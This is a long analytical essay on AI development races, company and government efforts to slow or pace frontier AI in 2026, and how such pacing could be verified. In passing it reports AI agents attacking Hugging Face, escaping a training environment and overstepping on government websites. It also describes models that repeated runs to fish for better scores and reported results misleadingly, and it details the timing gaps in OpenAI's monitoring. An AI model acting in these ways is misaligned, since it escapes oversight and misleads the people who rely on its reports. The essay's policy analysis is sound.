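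But customers can only punish developers for faults they notice. Suppose a model does a bank's accounts perfectly and would become dangerous only if it controlled a power grid. The bank has no reason to complain. A rival developer that spent an extra year looking for such a flaw would be selling an older product.

Courts usually act after harm is done. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank often exploded in crashes. Ford calculated in the 1970s that a repair would cost $11 a car, decided that was too much and sold the car without it. A jury later found the company liable. The verdict gave other carmakers a reason to take more care, but it came too late for the people who had burned to death. An AI catastrophe that killed millions might leave no company to sue or court to hear the case.

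Insurers can act earlier, by charging careless companies more. They do this well for fires and car crashes because they have records of thousands of past cases. They have no such records for an AI catastrophe, and no insurer could pay out $20 trillion. Nuclear power had a similar problem. American insurers would cover only a small part of a severe accident, so in 1957 Congress limited what plant owners would have to pay. The limit helped the industry grow but left some of the risk with the public.

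Reputation has had some visible effect. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). No regulator had ordered this expensive pause. In August, the company restricted work on a model called Astra because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models the following week, but they moved about 85% of the difference to other models. The restriction may well have made Astra safer, but it hardly reduced the total computing power going into this kind of work.

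Investors can weaken a company's incentive to be careful. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This suggests he expected public shareholders to push against that work. Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later.

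Some of the companies have also asked for rules that would bind them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules in early September, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). A company would have little need for such rules if customers and courts already gave it enough reason to be safe. David Sacks instead thinks large developers want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Both explanations could be true, since a rule can reduce a real danger and also benefit the company that proposed it.

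### Promises and dissent inside the companies

Companies can also commit to limits on their own work, but they can withdraw those commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that paused would be less able to do useful safety research.

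This is much the same reasoning that drives the teams in the race model, where a team that takes more care than its lead allows can lose to a less careful rival. The reasoning may be correct, but the promise was most valuable in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, and that is also when it became too hard to keep. Anyone relying on a company's remaining commitments has reason to ask whether they would survive the same pressure.

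Anthropic still publishes risk reports and lets outsiders check them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company has some reason to decide that it has not crossed a threshold when crossing it brings extra work and bad publicity.

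METR is a nonprofit that accepts no payment for these reviews, though developers give it free use of their models and it depends on them for access. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, and in a companion assessment it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers advance faster. That is a reasonable concern in a race, but it means the public cannot check the most important parts.

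A company's own staff are best placed to notice it cutting corners. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

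The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI holds the records. A company needs to protect its secrets, especially ones that could help a thief copy a model, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect other employees. An engineer who finds a worrying result now has to consider whether describing it to an outside evaluator in the wrong way could get them fired. If several engineers keep quiet, the company's leaders will also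 hear less about problems they would want to fix.

### Military competition and the Minab strike

Armies lack most of the incentives that restrain companies. A faster targeting system may help a commander win a battle, but its mistakes often harm foreign civilians, who, unlike a company's customers, cannot switch to another supplier and can rarely sue.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe leaders who believe that giving AI more control brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, but that refusing brings a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their country may well accept the 10% risk. Their opponents can reason the same way. If both sides go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%, and neither side has gained an advantage.

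The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each decision may have taken much longer, because many teams can check targets at the same time, but the pace leaves less time to notice an error.

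One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

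These explanations are compatible. Old intelligence could have put the school on a target list without any AI, and an officer with more time might have found the mistake. Until the Pentagon publishes the sequence of decisions that led to the strike, the evidence that AI caused the error is weak. There is stronger evidence that accountability was lacking, since nine months later neither the public nor the head of a company whose model was reportedly involved knew what the AI had done.

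At worst, this danger leads to a war that escalates before people can stop it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that an automated system might have launched a counterattack. Two rival states could both adopt such a system without wanting it, if each fears that the other will respond faster by taking people out of the decision.

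### When AI does the research

Most people learn from accidents and correct the cause, but recursive self-improvement could leave too little time to do this. Suppose developers release a new generation of models every 12 months and need six months to fix a serious flaw in how their models behave. They can fix the flaw before the next generation is released. If AI progress were five times as fast and fixes still took six months, developers would release a new generation every 2.4 months, and two more generations would be out before they had fixed the flaw in the first.

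Faster research would not cause this problem if safety work sped up equally, and OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. But AI agents may speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because they do best on tasks with a clear measure of success. A program can score a model's ability to write code within minutes, whereas nobody has a similarly quick way to confirm that a model is free of hidden aims.

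The work left to people also limits how much AI can speed up a project. If agents did 80% of a research project ten times as fast and people did the remaining 20% at the old speed, the whole project would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents' share took no time at all, the project would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects that the work hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing power will matter more as other obstacles shrink. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 workshop where experts disagreed over how far automation would go. Some expected full automation and a loss of human control, while others saw AI as an extension of the software tools that researchers already use.

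### How much AI research AI does now

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from 18 November, measured how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

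Some of this improvement may be due to the researchers, who also changed what they asked agents to do. If they learned to give agents mostly tasks that suited them, the success rate could have risen without the agents improving. Results also varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

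Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

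Neither figure shows how much faster the models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance was probably the main reason, but more staff or computing power could also explain some of the increase, and METR had no comparison group to rule that out. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company's chief executive called for a slower pace while METR was still collecting its evidence.

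A small experiment avoided that problem by assigning models at random. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task. It compared only the two models, so it does not show how much either would help someone who had been working without AI.

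Agents do much worse when they have to run a whole project. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

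Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and described the results misleadingly. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some of the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not match it. So the agents had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out, and a person would have had to check everything they reported.

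These results are fairly consistent. Agents can complete many short tasks that people choose and check, and this already seems to speed up some research, but they cannot yet replace the people who run it. Epoch AI tested only one method, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

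The time developers have to correct flaws can shrink well before AI does research alone. In the example above, progress at 1.9 times the old speed would bring a new generation every 6.3 months, and developers who need six months to fix a flaw would finish with about a week to spare. OpenAI wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". It promised to slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable, but it is still working towards the automated researcher. Kaplan wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", while his company was reporting that Claude led a quarter of its research. Both companies may be handling this carefully, but they decide for themselves how much care is enough.

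### Watching what happens when the lead shrinks

If the race model is right, developers should take less care when a rival is close behind. Researchers could check this if companies reported how many days they spend testing each AI system before release and how much of their computing power goes to safety research. Outsiders could then compare these figures with the size of each company's lead. If testing stayed just as thorough when a lead fell from six months to one, the incentives would look much better than the race model suggests, but if companies shortened testing every time their lead shrank, their voluntary promises would deserve very little trust.

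New laws would provide another test. If one state required developers to carry insurance against large disasters and another did not, researchers could see whether companies under the stricter law spent more on prevention. They would have to look specifically at precautions against rare events, because companies already have good reasons to prevent faults that annoy customers.

Investigators with full access could resolve some of the disputed cases. An independent reviewer could read OpenAI's records on the three dismissals and publish a finding without revealing the secrets involved. The Pentagon could disclose when someone last checked the intelligence on the Minab school, what the software recommended and how long the person who approved the strike spent on the decision.

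Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test of automated research. A model that matched a new human method by itself, and described its results honestly, would be a clear sign that full automation was getting closer. Measuring how long developers take to correct flaws would be just as useful. OpenAI's security upgrades after the July attack did not prevent another escape in September. Developers could record the time from the discovery of each serious flaw until outside testers confirm the repair, and compare it with the time between new models. If repairs regularly took longer, developers would be building each generation on unsolved problems from the last.

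## Whether development can be slowed or redirected

If developers cannot fix the flaws in one generation of AI before they build the next, the obvious remedy is to leave more time between generations. In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted to do this. They call it pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, whereas a pause stops some or all of the work for a time. In a comment reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

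### A treaty that worked and one that failed

Karnofsky concedes that steering has a poor record, but governments have sometimes done better with dangers that scientists could already measure.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the world has since stopped making nearly all of them. It helped that a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes instead. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that air samples showed rising emissions of one banned chemical. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

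The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could probably find most of the computers used to develop advanced AI. But AI research releases nothing into the air that would reveal it, and a country that continued in secret might gain a military advantage. A lasting slowdown would therefore need inspections.

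### OpenAI's August slowdown

Few people in the industry took slowing down seriously before 2026. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, but the leading developers carried on. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists a July 2026 appeal from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the early calls for limits.

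On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The decision followed a rule OpenAI had set in advance. Its safety framework, first published in 2023, reserves the label "Critical" for models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

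Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a wider slowdown, prompted partly by its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its two-week pause had affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones.

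OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring. Programs now monitor the most capable models whenever they use tools in this stage of training, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behavior. Staff are supposed to stop the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious warning is a false alarm. An agent might therefore misbehave for about an hour, whereas the agents in July cooperated for days. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, a substantial cost for a company racing its competitors.

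Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might warrant such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company stopped developing more capable models.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's position changed within a month. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this judgment.

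He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
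3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman and Musk supported the call, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described it as gaining traction. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that developers might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

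Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out building frontier AI, since nobody can reduce the risk to zero.

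Two days later OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, after the escape from its training environment and hours after it disclosed that agents had overstepped on government websites. Condon reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. On 23 October OpenAI announced that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself decided both when to pause and when the new safeguards were good enough.

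### Two statements on 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

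Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety, which could matter more than the delay if they stay there.

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence"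 than give up humanity's control over its future.

The proposal has large gaps. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They did argue that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

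Meanwhile, companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI, which was already selling Astra, released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These releases do not prove that the pledges were empty, because developers had started training the models months earlier. A delay that began in November would affect models released in 2027.

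### How much time these measures would gain

By Amodei's account, American companies in the AI race are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks seems like a long time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay more dangerous systems.

| Measure | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
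|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime, so when the training run starts in January, it will benefit from six more weeks of research.

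These median estimates have a wide range around them and come from the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to speed up its own development dramatically. Someone who thinks computing power matters more than research ideas would expect a delayed training run to slow progress more. Even so, the estimates show why the announced length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows AI down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

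Nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it is really waiting until January. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at the list of jobs running on the company's computers. Amodei considers such access the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and the White House's agreement with AI companies recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But these evaluators lack a bank supervisor's legal powers, so a company can ask them to leave or, as Anthropic did with METR, remove evidence from what they publish. An evaluator who finds that a company has secretly started a delayed run would be far more useful if the company could not stop them from telling a regulator.

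Evaluators could also check the other measures, most of which depend on what a company does with its computers and models before any public release.

### Tests before release and before internal use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for new laws. Among other things, he extends the outside tests and blocking power he proposed in June to cover work inside the companies. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever it started training the model or using it internally, and the government could stop either step.

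The extension to internal use matters because a test just before release would have come too late to prevent the July attack. A regulator could check public releases fairly easily, since everyone can see when a model goes on sale. For internal use, it would need evaluators inside the company or staff willing to report undeclared models.

Even with tests, officials must decide how much risk is too much. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks, but would rather have a government decide than trust companies to weigh public safety against their own plans. These judgments are even harder when models can recognize that they are being tested.

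### Limits on computing power for research

Governments could also limit the computing power that each company uses for AI research. Lifland and colleagues prefer this to blocking models that pass a capability threshold without enough safeguards. A limit on computing power requires fewer judgments about whether a particular model is safe.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 doing research and 40,000 serving customers, and a regulator caps research at 30,000 chips. The company can move the other 30,000 research chips to serving customers, so hospitals and businesses might get cheaper AI while the next generation arrives more slowly. The cap would also close the gap that let OpenAI move most of the computing power it saved on Astra to other models.

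Progress would slow by less than half, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. The cap would also weaken every year. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, work that takes 30,000 chips now would take 10,000 a year later. Regulators would have to lower the cap regularly or accept that companies could gradually do more under it.

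Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing. A company might label an experiment, or training on millions of customers' conversations, as customer service. To check, inspectors would need to compare the company's records of each job with the power and data it used.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

AI already helps to build its successors by doing ordinary tasks such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model could build the next one with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks companies may soon be able to do this and that none of them should. Since there is no obvious line between the two, he proposes requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. A government agency could extend the wait.

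A waiting period has the greatest effect when research is fastest. Suppose a company waits 60 days after finishing each model before using it to build the next one.

| Time AI needs to build its successor | Time between generations without the wait | Time between generations with the wait | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 150 days | 1.7 times |
| 30 days | 30 days | 90 days | 3 times |
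| 10 days | 10 days | 70 days | 7 times |

However fast the AI worked, it could not produce more than about six generations a year. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the maximum would be about 26, which would hardly limit development. This calculation simplifies real development, because older models can continue doing research during the wait.

A company could also release many small improvements and claim that none was significant. Lifland estimates a two-month delay on the assumption, which he calls generous, that the wait applies to every improvement, however small, from January 2027. To check compliance, evaluators could search the records of what staff asked the new model to do. Some cases would be hard to classify. For example, if an engineer used the model to find a bug in a training program, the fix might make the next model both safer and more capable.

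### Perplexity as a shared measure

Limits on capability need a common scale. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". If a model gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

For example, if a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is about 2.8. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between 2.8 equally likely words. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

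Evaluators could calculate perplexity the same way for every company, using a secret text so that nobody could train a model to memorize it. They would also have to adjust for differences in how the models divide text into pieces. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or long projects without improving its predictions of text, so a company could stay just inside a perplexity limit and then spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning.

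Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that directly either. Two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how much they can plan without writing anything down, so regulators would need to test for that separately.

### Laws, states and the courts

Voluntary measures last only as long as a company wants them to, which is why Amodei now asks for legislation. He wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Calvin had complained that Anthropic's earlier draft bill would do the opposite. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule.

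Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points and thinks liability is essential but not enough on its own. He notes that proposals to override state laws now at least offer some federal regulation in return, unlike the 2025 attempt. In October, OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing would require both joint action by developers and government measures to change their incentives, and promised concrete proposals soon.

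Amodei's principles are still only an outline. Trump opposes strict rules and can veto a bill, and Congress rarely overrides a veto. California could act sooner. Its Senate Bill 53 already regulates frontier developers, and companies that want to sell there must follow the state's rules. But states can do little about China and cannot easily inspect research in one another's data centres.

Companies that tried to slow down together without a law could face legal trouble. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less so that they can charge more. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal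 agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, tell companies that they may share a method for containing agents but may not agree on release dates.

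A company that slows down by itself, as Anthropic did in November, faces much less antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. A law that made every company wait 60 days would also avoid most of that risk, since the companies would be obeying the government. Antitrust law therefore poses the most difficulty for private agreements between rivals, which Karnofsky hoped for in 2022.

### Talks between the United States and China

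Amodei's third step depends on governments, and progress has been slow. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, they agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Soon afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. The White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no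 such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

A hotline between the United States and China could be useful well before any treaty. If a group of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, US officials could call to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. But a hotline would not let either country check what the other is training, and neither government has agreed to slow down.

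How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

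Amodei still rejects a pause. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in the second essay he supports three bills that would restrict chips to protect that lead, according to Mowshowitz. If a year of extra safety work were enough, the United States might be able to do most of it alone before China caught up. If the work took ten years, even very effective export controls probably would not hold China back long enough.

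### What could go wrong with a slowdown

Bostrom warned that AI could advance abruptly after a pause, because chips and methods would have kept improving. If methods improved at the recent rate for two years, the first training run afterwards would achieve about nine times as much with the same computing power, even without better chips. Developers would skip the intermediate models whose failures might have warned them.

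One reply is that developers could keep training during a slowdown, but in smaller steps. OpenAI ran smaller training runs in August while its largest one was on hold. Regulators could also raise a limit gradually at the end of a pause. MIRI's researchers would also restrict research to slow improvements in methods, but that requires much more intrusive inspection.

Bostrom also worries that a premature pause would leave people unwilling to pause again. Events in 2026 are mildly encouraging on this point, since OpenAI paused twice in three months and expected to do it again. However, those pauses were short and followed visible failures. Support would be much harder to maintain during a long pause in which nothing alarming happened, even if that was because the pause was working.

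The objection that worries companies most is that less careful rivals will catch up. If Anthropic is three months ahead, delaying its next model by six weeks could use up nearly half of its lead. Some of that time will go into guarding the model's weights, which should at least make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them.

Amodei also expects careful companies to influence the others. When someone chooses Anthropic over other companies because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that after a few such conversations, the companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Safety measures could plausibly spread this way, but Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention safety whether or not it decided their choice. He adds that Anthropic's place at the front encourages competitors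 to race as well as to copy its precautions.

In a footnote to the second essay, Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others to some extent when it is not in the lead. This is in tension with Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If a careful company keeps some of its influence after falling behind, it has room for a longer delay than its leaders might think.

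Other critics doubt that there is any reason to slow down. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Mark Riedl describes self-improvement as a "hype train" that the big AI companies are all boarding. Sceptics also suspect that Anthropic wants to attract regulation to the frontier while it keeps racing. Its six-week delay of a major product is some evidence against that suspicion, because such a delay is expensive. But the evidence is fairly weak, because outsiders cannot verify the delay and it may put off dangerous AI by only a few days.

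### What to do with the time

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way. In his view, studying them would have taught researchers little about how to align powerful AI. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be anywhere near enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping.

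They are partly talking about different work. Some safety measures mostly need time, while others need more capable models to study or use.

| Safety work | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|
| Separating training computers from the internet | Time for engineers to move each project |
| Protecting weights from thieves | Time to build and test defences |
| Writing laws and training inspectors | Time for legislatures and agencies |
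| Searching for hidden goals in today's models | Time and computing power |
| Checking whether alignment methods still work on more capable AI | More capable models |
| Having AI find and repair security flaws | More capable models, then time to install the repairs |

OpenAI's August slowdown is a good example of work that needed time. The company knew how to isolate its research systems better, but had to examine each project separately before work could safely resume. It moved safety projects to the new systems first. None of this required more capable models, though OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon.

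Spending time on safety does not guarantee success, as the September escape showed. OpenAI may have needed longer after July, or it may have fixed the wrong things. A two-week pause also leaves little time to study why agents behave as they do, as opposed to containing them more securely.

After training a new model, a company could wait 60 to 90 days before anyone used it to build a stronger one. During that time, researchers could study the model and use it to repair software, outside evaluators could search it for hidden goals, and the company could learn whether methods that worked on the previous generation still worked. This makes a waiting period more attractive than a delay before training, when the model researchers most need to understand does not yet exist. Security is the exception. It has to be ready before training, because a company must protect a model's weights from the day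 it creates them.

Amodei also lists public deliberation as a reason to slow down, but a parliament could easily need more than 90 days to agree on a law.

### What would show that pacing works

Anthropic's delay is an early test of whether development can be slowed. In January, embedded evaluators could publish when pretraining began and how the company used its computers during the delay. If Anthropic had moved most of the computing power to other capabilities research, the delay would have changed the schedule without slowing the company much.

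Evaluators could also report whether the six weeks had made the next model safer. They might hire a team to try to steal a dummy set of weights before and after the security work. If the team succeeded in six of ten attempts before the work and one of ten after it, Anthropic would have evidence that the six weeks had improved security. If the results barely changed, that would suggest the company had restarted because the time was up.

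Estimates of the speed of progress, like the one METR has already made for Anthropic, would show whether efforts to pace development were slowing the industry as a whole. If several companies adopted waiting periods and progress kept accelerating, either the waits would be too short or the companies would be evading them. If progress slowed while the companies kept buying more chips, pacing would be a likely explanation.

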